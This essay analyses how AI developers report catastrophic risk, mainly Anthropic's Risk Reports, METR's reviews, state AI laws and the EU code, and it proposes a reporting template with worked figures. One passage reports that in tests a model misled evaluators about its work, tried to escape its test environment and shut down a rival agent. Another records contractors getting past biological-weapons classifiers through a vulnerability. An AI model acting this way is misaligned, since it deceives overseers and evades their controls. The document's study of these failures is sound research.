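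Suppose a hacker directs a chatbot at every step of a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage. The cyberattack part of the definition covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes this attack. It could cover the same attack if the hacker gave the model a target and left it to work alone. A developer that assessed only what these definitions cover would therefore include human attackers who use biological weapons but leave out most hackers who use its model as a tool.

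The definitions mainly determine which risks developers must assess and report, not who compensates the victims. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties for failing to comply, which run up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. Both states' laws leave other legal duties and remedies in place, so the 120 victims could still sue under tort law. New York's amended act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible, but it does not specify when that argument should succeed.

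The original New York bill went further and would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as the National Law Review explains. The Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* objected that developers would have to answer for harms they "did not cause and could not control". That objection is hard to reconcile with the rule about intervening actors, which held a developer responsible only if it had contributed substantially to the harm and had a reasonable chance to prevent it. Thezvi thought a developer that met all the conditions had made a serious mistake. New York probably had less need for a detailed rule about causation once it dropped the prohibition, because a duty to assess a risk burdens a developer much less than a ban on releasing a model.

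The Rhode Island General Assembly's bill *H 8052* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. It would make developers liable, however careful they had been, if an AI system caused injury through conduct that would be a tort or crime in a human. This would apply only if neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended that conduct or caused it through negligence. A developer could therefore be liable under the bill if its model attacked someone on its own, but if a malicious user intended the attack, the victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law against the developer.

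### What a published estimate can prove

In court, a developer can cite a risk estimate published before an attack as evidence that it took care to look for the danger, test its model and choose safeguards to match. But victims can use the same estimate as evidence that the company foresaw the kind of harm they suffered. Williams and colleagues think the developer's position is especially weak if it recognises a risk, introduces safeguards and later relaxes them because a competitor has weaker ones. It can then hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

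The Port Authority's 1985 warning counted against it at trial, as evidence that the owner had known about the danger of a car bomb. On appeal, the warning helped as part of the Port Authority's record of studying threats and weighing its options, because immunity applied only if it had really exercised judgement about security.

An estimate with numbers can do more than show foresight. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size:

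burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

In the earlier example where nine groups in ten used an unguarded rival, dropping the developer's safeguards added 0.0038 catastrophes a year. If a catastrophe costs $10 billion, the added harm is $38 million a year. A developer that dropped the safeguards to save $20 million a year would look negligent under the formula. If it could show that every group would have used the rival, the added harm would be zero and it would not look negligent. A court would then have to settle the dispute about baselines, with the developer's own published figures as evidence.

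A lawyer might therefore advise a developer to publish as little as possible, or to write "low" instead of a number. Silence gives limited protection, because courts also ask what a reasonable company should have foreseen, and the three state laws require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Understating the danger is also risky, because all three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company is therefore safer publishing an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong than one it had reason to doubt.

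An estimate can also miss the route to the harm. Anthropic's February report covered biological misuse but overlooked the contractors whose traffic had no classifiers. If one of them had used Claude in an attack, Anthropic could have said it hadn't foreseen this route. That defense might not have helped much, because courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and the report covered that kind.

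Under the federal rules of evidence, victims generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, so a developer can strengthen a filter after an attack without admitting fault. That rule doesn't protect a warning published before the attack. Suppose the company in the poisoning case had published a report that described the gap in its filter and promised a repair within a week. The report would be good evidence of diligence if the company had then made the repair and the poisoner had found another way in. If the gap was still open two months later, the report would probably be the victims' best evidence.

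## How developers report the split today

Outsiders can separate a developer's part in a risk from everyone else's only if the developer publishes enough information. Anthropic has written rules for its own reporting on this, and it has published two Risk Reports that readers can check against those rules.

### Anthropic's rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires every Risk Report to analyse the residual risk for each threat model, give an overall rating, and weigh the benefits. The policy calls this residual risk "absolute" risk. Each report describes the situation as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It includes an internal model if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale,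 fully autonomous research inside the company automatically qualifies.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add relatively little to the ecosystem risk. Without that promise, a company could truthfully report a small marginal risk and never mention that the absolute risk was significant.

If Anthropic has determined that the industry-wide risk is high, and it justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal risk, it has to disclose four more things:

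- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones
- what it did to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation

At Anthropic, a Risk Report is normally approved by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They then share it with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body that can request external reviews. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

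The disclosures would show how Anthropic thought its rivals compared and how much that had affected its conclusion, so a reader could redo the reasoning with a different baseline. But Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions apply. The policy doesn't specify how much risk is "high", or when marginal risk has a "major" role in a decision rather than a partial one.

The condition about industry-wide risk is also ambiguous, because it refers to the risk from "AI systems such as ours". In February, Anthropic had described industry-wide risk as the risk if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Suppose a careful developer's models have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and those of four careless rivals each have an independent 1% chance. The actual total is about 4.0%, but it would be about 0.5% if all five developers were like the careful one. A careful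 developer that used the February definition might conclude that the risk was not high and publish none of the four disclosures, even though this is the situation in which it would be most tempted to argue that its own share was small.

### What the two reports rated

The table gives Anthropic's ratings in both reports, along with what mainly kept each risk down in February according to the company.

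| Threat model | February 2026 | Main reason for the February rating | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings (called sabotage in February) | Very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous goals; monitoring | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Model far from able to automate the work | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Classifiers and other safeguards | Higher, but not above "low" |
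| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Model not yet able to help well-resourced teams | No reported change |

The reasons for each rating show what could make it wrong. Of the four ratings, only the one for known weapons depended mainly on safeguards against malicious users, so the gap in the contractors' classifiers undermined only that rating. The other three depended more on what the models could do or were inclined to do, which can change whenever Anthropic trains a new model.

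ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", but Anthropic's February table has "very low", so this rating had also risen. The company's best task-based tests no longer helped much because the models had reached the top of the scale. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems. Anthropic thought that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

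In the February report, Anthropic said its assessments would address both the marginal risk of its own systems and the hypothetical risk from an industry that resembled it. But the report's summary table gives one rating for each threat model and doesn't specify which risk it describes. A reader who sees "very low" for known weapons can't tell from the table whether Claude adds little to what rivals' models already offer, or whether the danger would be small even if every company behaved like Anthropic.

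None of the four ratings is a number, and none divides the risk between the company's decisions and an attacker's. Anthropic did use a figure to illustrate how serious sabotage might be, when it prioritised cases in which a misbehaving model would raise the chance of another global catastrophe by 50% or more. If the yearly chance of such a catastrophe were 10 in 10,000, successful sabotage of this kind would add at least 5 in 10,000. The 50% figure describes the harm if sabotage happens, not how likely sabotage is or how much Anthropic's monitoring reduces that likelihood.

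### How benefits entered the February decision

Anthropic concluded in February that because the risks were low, its continued development and deployment passed "a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it had in mind came from remaining a leading AI company and included promoting especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices feasible for the industry, and informing the world about the technology.

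This argument could justify staying in business without justifying a particular release. Suppose a company's presence in the industry produces 10 units of benefit and its models cause 4 units of expected harm. It then releases a model that adds 1 unit of benefit and 3 of expected harm. The company's total benefit still exceeds its total expected harm, 11 units to 7, but its net benefit has fallen from 6 to 4. A reader needs the benefits and harms of the release itself to notice this.

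The test may also measure benefits and risks against different baselines. Anthropic's benefits are measured against a world where it is not a leading developer, so its risks should be too. The risk estimate would then account for any pressure Anthropic's products have put on rivals to move faster and any improvement Anthropic has brought about in their safety practices.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

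Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in stages. In an interim assessment, it called the risk "very low, but higher" than before. It had seen a model willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions of that model had occasionally hidden what they were doing. But Anthropic did not think this significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful actions.

By August, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. An article in the Japanese trade publication @IT, *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, describes other behaviour that contributed. In controlled tests, Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. When several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, Mythos 5 shut down one of the others. The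 researchers had designed these situations to draw out dangerous tendencies, so the results show that the model can be led to behave this way but don't measure how often it would in ordinary use.

The August report came closest to separating Anthropic's own conduct from other people's when it discussed misalignment. One of its eight main claims concerned misalignment that someone had deliberately engineered. Anthropic also distinguished between harm from its internal use of its models and harm from customers' use. For the kinds of misalignment it considered here, it thought customers' use was less likely than internal use to cause catastrophic harm. But it was less confident that safeguards would prevent harm from customers' use, rating prevention "somewhat likely" there and "likely" in most of the internal cases.

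Those words could describe very different shares of the risk. Suppose that without safeguards, internal use would cause nine out of ten catastrophes and customers' use would cause the other one. Suppose also that safeguards prevent 80% of the catastrophes from internal use but only 60% of those from customers' use. Of every ten potential catastrophes, 1.8 from internal use and 0.4 from customers' use would remain. Customers' use would then account for 18% of the remaining risk, up from 10% before safeguards, and the other 82% would remain even if the models were kept private. These percentages are invented, but even rough estimates of this kind from Anthropic would let readers see how much a release decision affects the risk from misalignment.

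### Weapons, thresholds and missing incidents

Besides the classifier gap, the August report described a second weapons-related security lapse. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), Anthropic learned in April 2026 that several contractors had exploited a vulnerability to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview. The model ran without biological-weapons classifiers for about two weeks. The lapse involved both an external threat from the contractors and a vulnerability of Anthropic's own.

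The same article accuses Anthropic of relaxing its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers, but since May 2026 it has covered only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. A model that would have crossed the old threshold might not cross the new one, even though it is just as dangerous. Readers therefore can't conclude that the risk has stayed the same because no model has crossed the threshold.

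The new threshold does help in one way to separate Anthropic's part from its rivals'. A model meets it if a team could use the model to do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic gives a world with only 2023's best AI models as an example of "otherwise". With that baseline, a model can't fall below the threshold just because a rival has released one equally helpful to attackers.

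Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it whether the August report was honest. The model said the report was mostly candid but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified. It also objected that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly and that the public report left out the most informative incident. Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published it. A company's own product is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, but the last objection is serious because readers can't judge whether an outsider, the model or the developer's own lapse was mostly responsible for an incident that the developer omits.

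thezvi was at first sceptical of Risk Reports but came to appreciate them because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it didn't have to publish. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones in the reports, and was more surprised that Anthropic reported them than that they had happened.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic's claims about automated research have received the most detailed outside scrutiny. In its May 2026 review, METR found the February rating of "very low" inadequately supported and criticised Anthropic's use of a survey of employees who had used Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was flawed. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as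 a negative one.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do the work alone. This was probably the most important criticism, because Anthropic's February rating depended on Claude being far from fully automating that research, and a team could work much faster while still needing humans for every major decision.

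METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests since the release of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* to cover the anticipated changes. So the February rating was probably right, but readers of the original report had no good way to know that.

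The next review, published in October, covered misalignment in the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR says that Anthropic's feedback did not change the review's conclusions. But even an unused veto discourages frank criticism. Anthropic's policy sets a higher standard for full external reviews, in which reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish their concerns.

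METR had much more access for its November work on automated research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the August report, internal test scores and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low. However, it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research by then. The two findings are compatible because a model can cross an early-warning threshold while the risk is still low.

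### How fast research is accelerating

One way to meet that threshold is for AI to have plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. METR's evidence concerns this condition. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes 2, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the pace had doubled.

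The answer also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with progress "in the absence of significant AI contributions". If AI had already sped up research by 10% before October 2025, METR's figure of 1.9 would be about 2.1 relative to research without AI. A small, uncertain correction to the baseline could therefore move the estimate across the threshold.

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and concluded that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Ruling out another explanation is more convincing than asking employees how much AI helps them. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, far more than the measured increase in progress. Such estimates may be too high for the reasons METR gave in its May review, and Anthropic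 notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

Much of the evidence came from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had been fairly steady apart from a jump with Mythos. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) This is a practical reason for Risk Reports to cover internal deployment, which the developer controls almost entirely and whose effects outsiders can't observe by testing the company's products.

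Outsiders can't check much of METR's analysis either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions.

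Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster, making the risks worse.

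This argument is reasonable, since the information could change what rivals do, but it would not justify withholding everything. A developer could publish the share of the acceleration it attributes to AI, with a range, without explaining which techniques produced it. McCandlish also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy.

### What Anthropic activated in November

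Anthropic's public position changed quickly around the time of METR's assessment. In an amendment to its prospectus, it first warned that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* notes that the company also admitted it had not always recognised significant acceleration immediately. That admission makes METR's finding about the July models more plausible.

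On November 10, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said, with uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is going.

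Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic announced on the eve of its stock-market debut that it had activated part of its safety framework. This was almost certainly the part about automated research, since Anthropic had told investors eight days earlier that it had met the threshold for that part.

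Meeting it doesn't require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The policy lists five things the company will do:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- test its models systematically for misalignment, including by examining their internal workings
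- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish the status of this work in Risk Reports, subject to review by at least one independent expert party

Anthropic had already made progress on the fourth. The company reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed a related goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with its bounty programmes for people who find ways past its biological-weapons classifiers. That goal covered only chemical and biological weapons, so completing it doesn't show that Anthropic can do as well against every kind of misuse.

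The distinction between future and current models could also delay a full external review. Anthropic must have one if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that readers would need to assess the risk. But it defines a "highly capable" model as one that has crossed the threshold, and it doesn't think Mythos 5.2 has. The company could therefore have met the threshold without yet having a model that triggers the full review, although the more limited review in the list above would still apply.

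### Was marginal risk part of the justification?

Anthropic did not cite marginal risk as a reason when it announced that it had met the threshold. The threshold compares the pace of AI progress with its earlier pace, so a rival's equally dangerous model would not be a reason to consider it unmet. The announcement did not commit Anthropic to the four extra disclosures or to approval by the Board and the Trust, which depend on a separate decision about whether to go ahead despite a high industry-wide risk.

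Anthropic's wider case for continuing depends on what other developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on November 30, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also argued that a responsible company's good influence on its rivals could make the overall risk from AI lower than if that company didn't exist.

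This claim goes further than saying that Anthropic adds little risk, because it means that the company's marginal risk is negative compared with a world without Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges a tension, since a leading company influences others more but also accelerates the field. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 0.5% risk, and its example reduces the risk from each of four rivals from 1.0% to 0.8%. Anthropic then reduces the total by about 0.3 percentage points. But if it also makes the rivals hurry, so that each one's risk falls only to 0.9%, Anthropic raises the total by about 0.1 points. Nobody has measured these effects precisely enough to know which case is more realistic.

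It is also unclear whether Anthropic's rules on marginal risk would cover such an argument. The rules apply to claims that its own risks look lower relative to those that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Amodei claims that Anthropic makes those other systems safer, which would mean their risks are not entirely unavoidable. If a future Risk Report relied heavily on that claim, asking the Board and the Trust to approve it would serve the rules' purpose, but a narrow reading of the definition might not require this.

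Amodei wrote that whether someone can misuse an AI system depends on its developer's safeguards, and whether people lose control of one depends on how carefully the developer trains and examines it. He rejected the idea of "some fixed, random probability of disaster". His view puts much of the responsibility for reducing both misuse and misalignment on companies like his own. According to Techkoll, Future of Life Institute chair Max Tegmark goes further and considers Anthropic the company most to blame for taking risks with recursive self-improvement.

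Anthropic's actions that month covered most of the decisions it controls. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, besides delaying training, the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models, limited internal use of one, and planned to try waiting 14 days before using new, more capable models to help develop their successors. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary one.

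A split estimate could also use information about these measures. The training delay affects every threat model, the clusters mainly affect theft, and the 14-day wait mainly affects misalignment and runaway acceleration. Without even a rough estimate of how much each measure reduces the risk, a reader can't tell whether the company is making its biggest changes where they matter most.

### Other developers

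OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also take other developers' models into account, but under their published rules the public would learn less about how they do so. OpenAI has to announce it publicly if it lowers its safeguards because of a rival, but not if it merely counts rivals' models when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic's extra disclosures could cover both situations because they depend on its reasoning, not on whether it lowers its safeguards. However, they apply only if Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high.

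Google DeepMind's clause on lowering security because of other available models doesn't require the company to tell the public about the comparison. A reader who saw only the resulting security level couldn't tell whether the company thought theft was unlikely, given the attackers and its own defences, or thought a stolen model would be of little use to the thief because of what competitors had released.

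Meta lets the control group in an uplift study use existing AI models. Readers would need to know which models those were before treating a finding of little uplift as reassuring.

State laws may not fill these gaps. A large developer could probably publish the summaries that California, New York and Illinois require without separating marginal risk from absolute risk, or its own decisions from an attacker's. GovAI hopes that other companies will adopt Risk Reports. If they copied only the format, each would publish a rating like Anthropic's "low" that covers the developer and the attacker together, and each would define the risk differently.

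## What a report should state so that readers can separate the parts

To separate the parts of a rating like "low", a reader needs the estimates that went into it and the comparison behind each one. There is no settled list of what to report. Ziosi and colleagues left recording and reporting out of their survey of open problems to keep it manageable. The eight items below are roughly the minimum a reader needs to redo the calculations in the earlier examples.

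### Eight things to publish

1. The threat model and the period. An estimate for lone amateurs is no guide to the risk from trained teams, and 0.012 catastrophes a year is 0.12 over ten years.
2. The decision and its alternatives. A developer with a finished model can usually withhold it, release it with safeguards or publish its weights. The reader has to know which two of these the developer compared.
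3. The absolute risk under each alternative. With all the totals, a reader can make any comparison, including ones the developer would rather avoid.
4. The marginal risk against one fixed and one current baseline. The current baseline shows what the developer could prevent by holding back, and the fixed one shows how far small increases have added up.
5. Assumptions about attackers and rivals. These include how many groups try, how skilled they are, how often they get past the safeguards, whether the release itself attracts more of them, and which other models they could use. The developer controls the safeguards but has to guess at most of the rest.
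6. The interaction, left unassigned. A separate figure lets readers see how much of a combined rise is open to dispute.
7. The uncertainty. The reader needs a range for each input and for the result, and has to know whether the central figure is a median or an average.
8. What would change the estimate. The developer should name specific events, such as a rival's release or the discovery of a gap in a classifier, and estimate how far each would move the figure.

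Only part of this list comes from published proposals. The items on the threat model, the assumptions and the uncertainty draw on Kapoor and colleagues' framework for open models. The item on naming the baseline draws on *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, and the item on residual risk draws on Anthropic's policy. The last item resembles a rule in the EU's code of practice.

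The remaining items are inferred from the worked examples and are not an established standard. They are the period, the totals for options the developer rejected, the use of two baselines instead of one, and the unassigned interaction.

### A specimen

The table gives the eight items for the ten-group example. The last column describes the same release if nine of the ten groups already used an equally capable rival model with no safeguards. Risks are in expected catastrophes per year.

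| Item | No comparable rival | Nine groups use an unguarded rival |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and period | Ten capable groups try to cause a catastrophe; one year | Same |
| Decision | Release with safeguards | Same |
| Absolute risk if the developer withholds the model | 0.010 | 0.0460 |
| Absolute risk if it releases the model with safeguards | 0.012 | 0.0462 |
| Absolute risk if it publishes the weights and every group uses them | 0.050 | 0.050 |
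| Guarded release compared with a fixed baseline (no AI) | +0.002 | +0.0362 |
| Guarded release compared with a current baseline (models now available) | +0.002 | +0.0002 |
| Attackers and rivals | 0.1% succeed alone and 0.5% with help; 5% get past the safeguards; the release attracts nobody new | Same, but the nine gain nothing from the developer's model |
| Interaction if the number of groups doubles | 0.002, unassigned | 0.0002, unassigned |
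| 90% range for the risk added over the current baseline | 0.0002 to 0.009 (median 0.0013, average 0.0025) | Not estimated; depends heavily on how many groups really use the rival |
| What would change the added risk | 0.006 if only the skilled groups get past the safeguards; 0.014 if the release attracts ten more groups | The first column applies if the rival withdraws its model |

If the developer had published only the total of 0.012, readers couldn't have known that 0.010 of it would remain if the developer withheld the model, and that the release accounts for the other sixth. The total would also be 0.012 if the background risk were 0.0119 and the model added only 0.0001.

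The total would be about four times as high if every group got the model's help, so the 5% access figure is worth checking closely. A reader can also see which errors the developer could correct. The release would add 0.004 instead of 0.002 if twice as many groups got past the safeguards, or if twice as many groups tried. The developer can reduce how many get past by improving its safeguards, but it has little power over how many try.

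The two columns show that reporting only a current baseline can mislead readers. When the careless rival appears, the developer's marginal figure falls to a tenth of what it was, while the total almost quadruples. A reader who saw only the marginal figure would think things had improved. The fixed-baseline figure shows that they had not, though nearly all of its 0.0362 comes from the rival.

The row for published weights is an upper limit for the year, because some groups couldn't run the model themselves. But published weights stay available after the year ends, so a report that compared this option with the others would also need to cover a longer period.

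### What the EU's code requires

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) contains the most detailed official rules for such reports. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can show they comply with the AI Act by following it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

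Under that chapter, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risk and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning tested with methods that bring out as much of its ability as possible. This comparison is close to the one between 0.012 and 0.050 in the specimen.

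The table shows how the official rules treat each element. "Required" means the developer has to report it. "Optional" means the developer may use it to meet a broader duty or leave it out. "Absent" means it isn't in the reporting rules.

| Element | EU code, Model Report | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, published report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Required | Optional |
| Period of the estimate | Absent | Absent |
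| How the developer decided to go ahead | Required | Optional |
| Risk under rejected alternatives, such as withholding | Absent | Absent |
| Absolute risk with safeguards | Required, in numbers or words | Optional |
| Risk without safeguards | Required, through the "fully elicited" comparison | Optional |
| Fixed baseline | Absent, except human scores on some tests | Absent |
| Current baseline | Optional | Absent |
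| Assumptions about attackers | Required only as part of how people would use the model | Absent |
| Assumptions about rivals | Optional | Absent |
| Unassigned interaction | Absent | Absent |
| Uncertainty | Required | Absent |
| What would change the estimate | Required | Absent |

The code would give the AI Office much of the information that readers of Anthropic's one-word ratings lack, but it wouldn't fully separate the developer's contribution to the risk from the attacker's. A signatory can give its estimate as a score such as "moderate", which covers both together. The code also lists the number, ability and motivation of malicious actors alongside the developer's release strategy and weak security as possible sources of risk. Signatories have to consider these sources, but they don't have to report how much of the risk depends on each.

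The current baseline comparison is optional: a signatory can use it to claim an exemption from some duties by showing that its model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". For each kind of risk, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. This compares the new model with an existing one but doesn't estimate the added risk.

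Most of this information goes to the AI Office, not the public. The Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. Signatories must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. A public summary could contain less than the specimen, even though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". CSET may be right about risk management as a whole.

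### What the state laws require

California's law has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes almost identical reporting duties and takes effect a year later.

Both laws require a public report with each new frontier model. The report's seven basic items include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but no estimate of risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their own frameworks.

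The developer's own framework therefore determines most of what the summaries contain. If the framework produces one-word ratings, the developer can probably comply by publishing one. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. The law encourages developers to follow or exceed the industry's best practices in these disclosures but doesn't require it, according to the text reproduced by AGORA.

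Both laws define catastrophic risk against a fixed baseline by excluding information available without AI models, but they don't require the developer to publish a comparison with that baseline.

Both states also normally require large developers to submit a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public won't see these summaries, which are exempt from public-records requests. New York may eventually require more than California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could perhaps use this authority to specify a baseline or a format for estimates.

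### Would numbers give false precision?

A developer could reasonably object that it doesn't know whether ten groups or fifty will try to cause a catastrophe, and that a figure like 0.0462 would mislead people. Such a figure makes sense only in an invented example. Real estimates should have at most one significant digit and include a range.

Vague words like "acceptable" also let a company change what its standards mean without changing the text. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit limit makes it visible when a company later weakens its standards.

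A calibrated verbal scale is a compromise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, assigns a probability range to each of its likelihood terms. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, "very unlikely" means 0% to 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0% to 1%. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately, based on the evidence and how consistent it is.

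If Anthropic changed its misalignment rating from "very low" in August because it had become less certain, as thezvi thought, a separate confidence rating would have let it keep the "very low" rating and lower its confidence instead.

But the IPCC's probability terms are too coarse for catastrophes. In the ten-group example, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 1.0% with no model, 1.2% with the guarded model and 4.9% if every group gets help. All three are "very unlikely". A scale with more steps below 10% could separate 4.9% from the other two, but no practical set of words would reliably distinguish 1.0% from 1.2%.

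Ranges work better for the effect of a decision, provided the developer gives a range for the difference between the total risk with the decision and the total without it. Calculating that range by subtracting the ends of one total's range from the ends of the other's would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the same unknown number of attackers affects both totals. The EU's code already allows ranges of probability and damage as one format for estimates. A report would probably be most useful if it gave a calibrated word for each total, a separate confidence rating, and a numerical range for the risk that the decision adds.

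### Secrets and missing data

Some details would help attackers. In the earlier example with two routes to the model, publishing a separate access figure for each would show attackers which one to use. The specimen needs only the overall figure, which assumes attackers choose their best route, so the developer could publish that figure and give the breakdown to a reviewer or regulator. The other items are mostly assumptions and results, which contain no instructions.

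A developer could still use security as an excuse to remove anything embarrassing. Both state laws allow redactions in the documents they require only where necessary to protect, for example, trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. These rules let a regulator check a redaction later, but they don't help a reader now. METR's heavily redacted November review shows how large that problem can be.

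Developers also lack data about their rivals. Under the EU's code, a signatory can use another company's model as a safe reference only if it knows enough about that model's design, abilities and safeguards, and it must add a margin for whatever it doesn't know. A developer will rarely know that much about a closed rival.

A developer that lacks data on a rival should still include the comparison, using two columns as in the specimen. It can calculate the result with and without the rival and say which case it thinks is more likely. It may also be able to get some of the missing data. The Frontier Model Forum mentions forums in which developers voluntarily disclose risks to one another. Developers could use these to exchange rough results on how often attackers get past their safeguards, without revealing the methods.

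### Would developers assign the risk to others?

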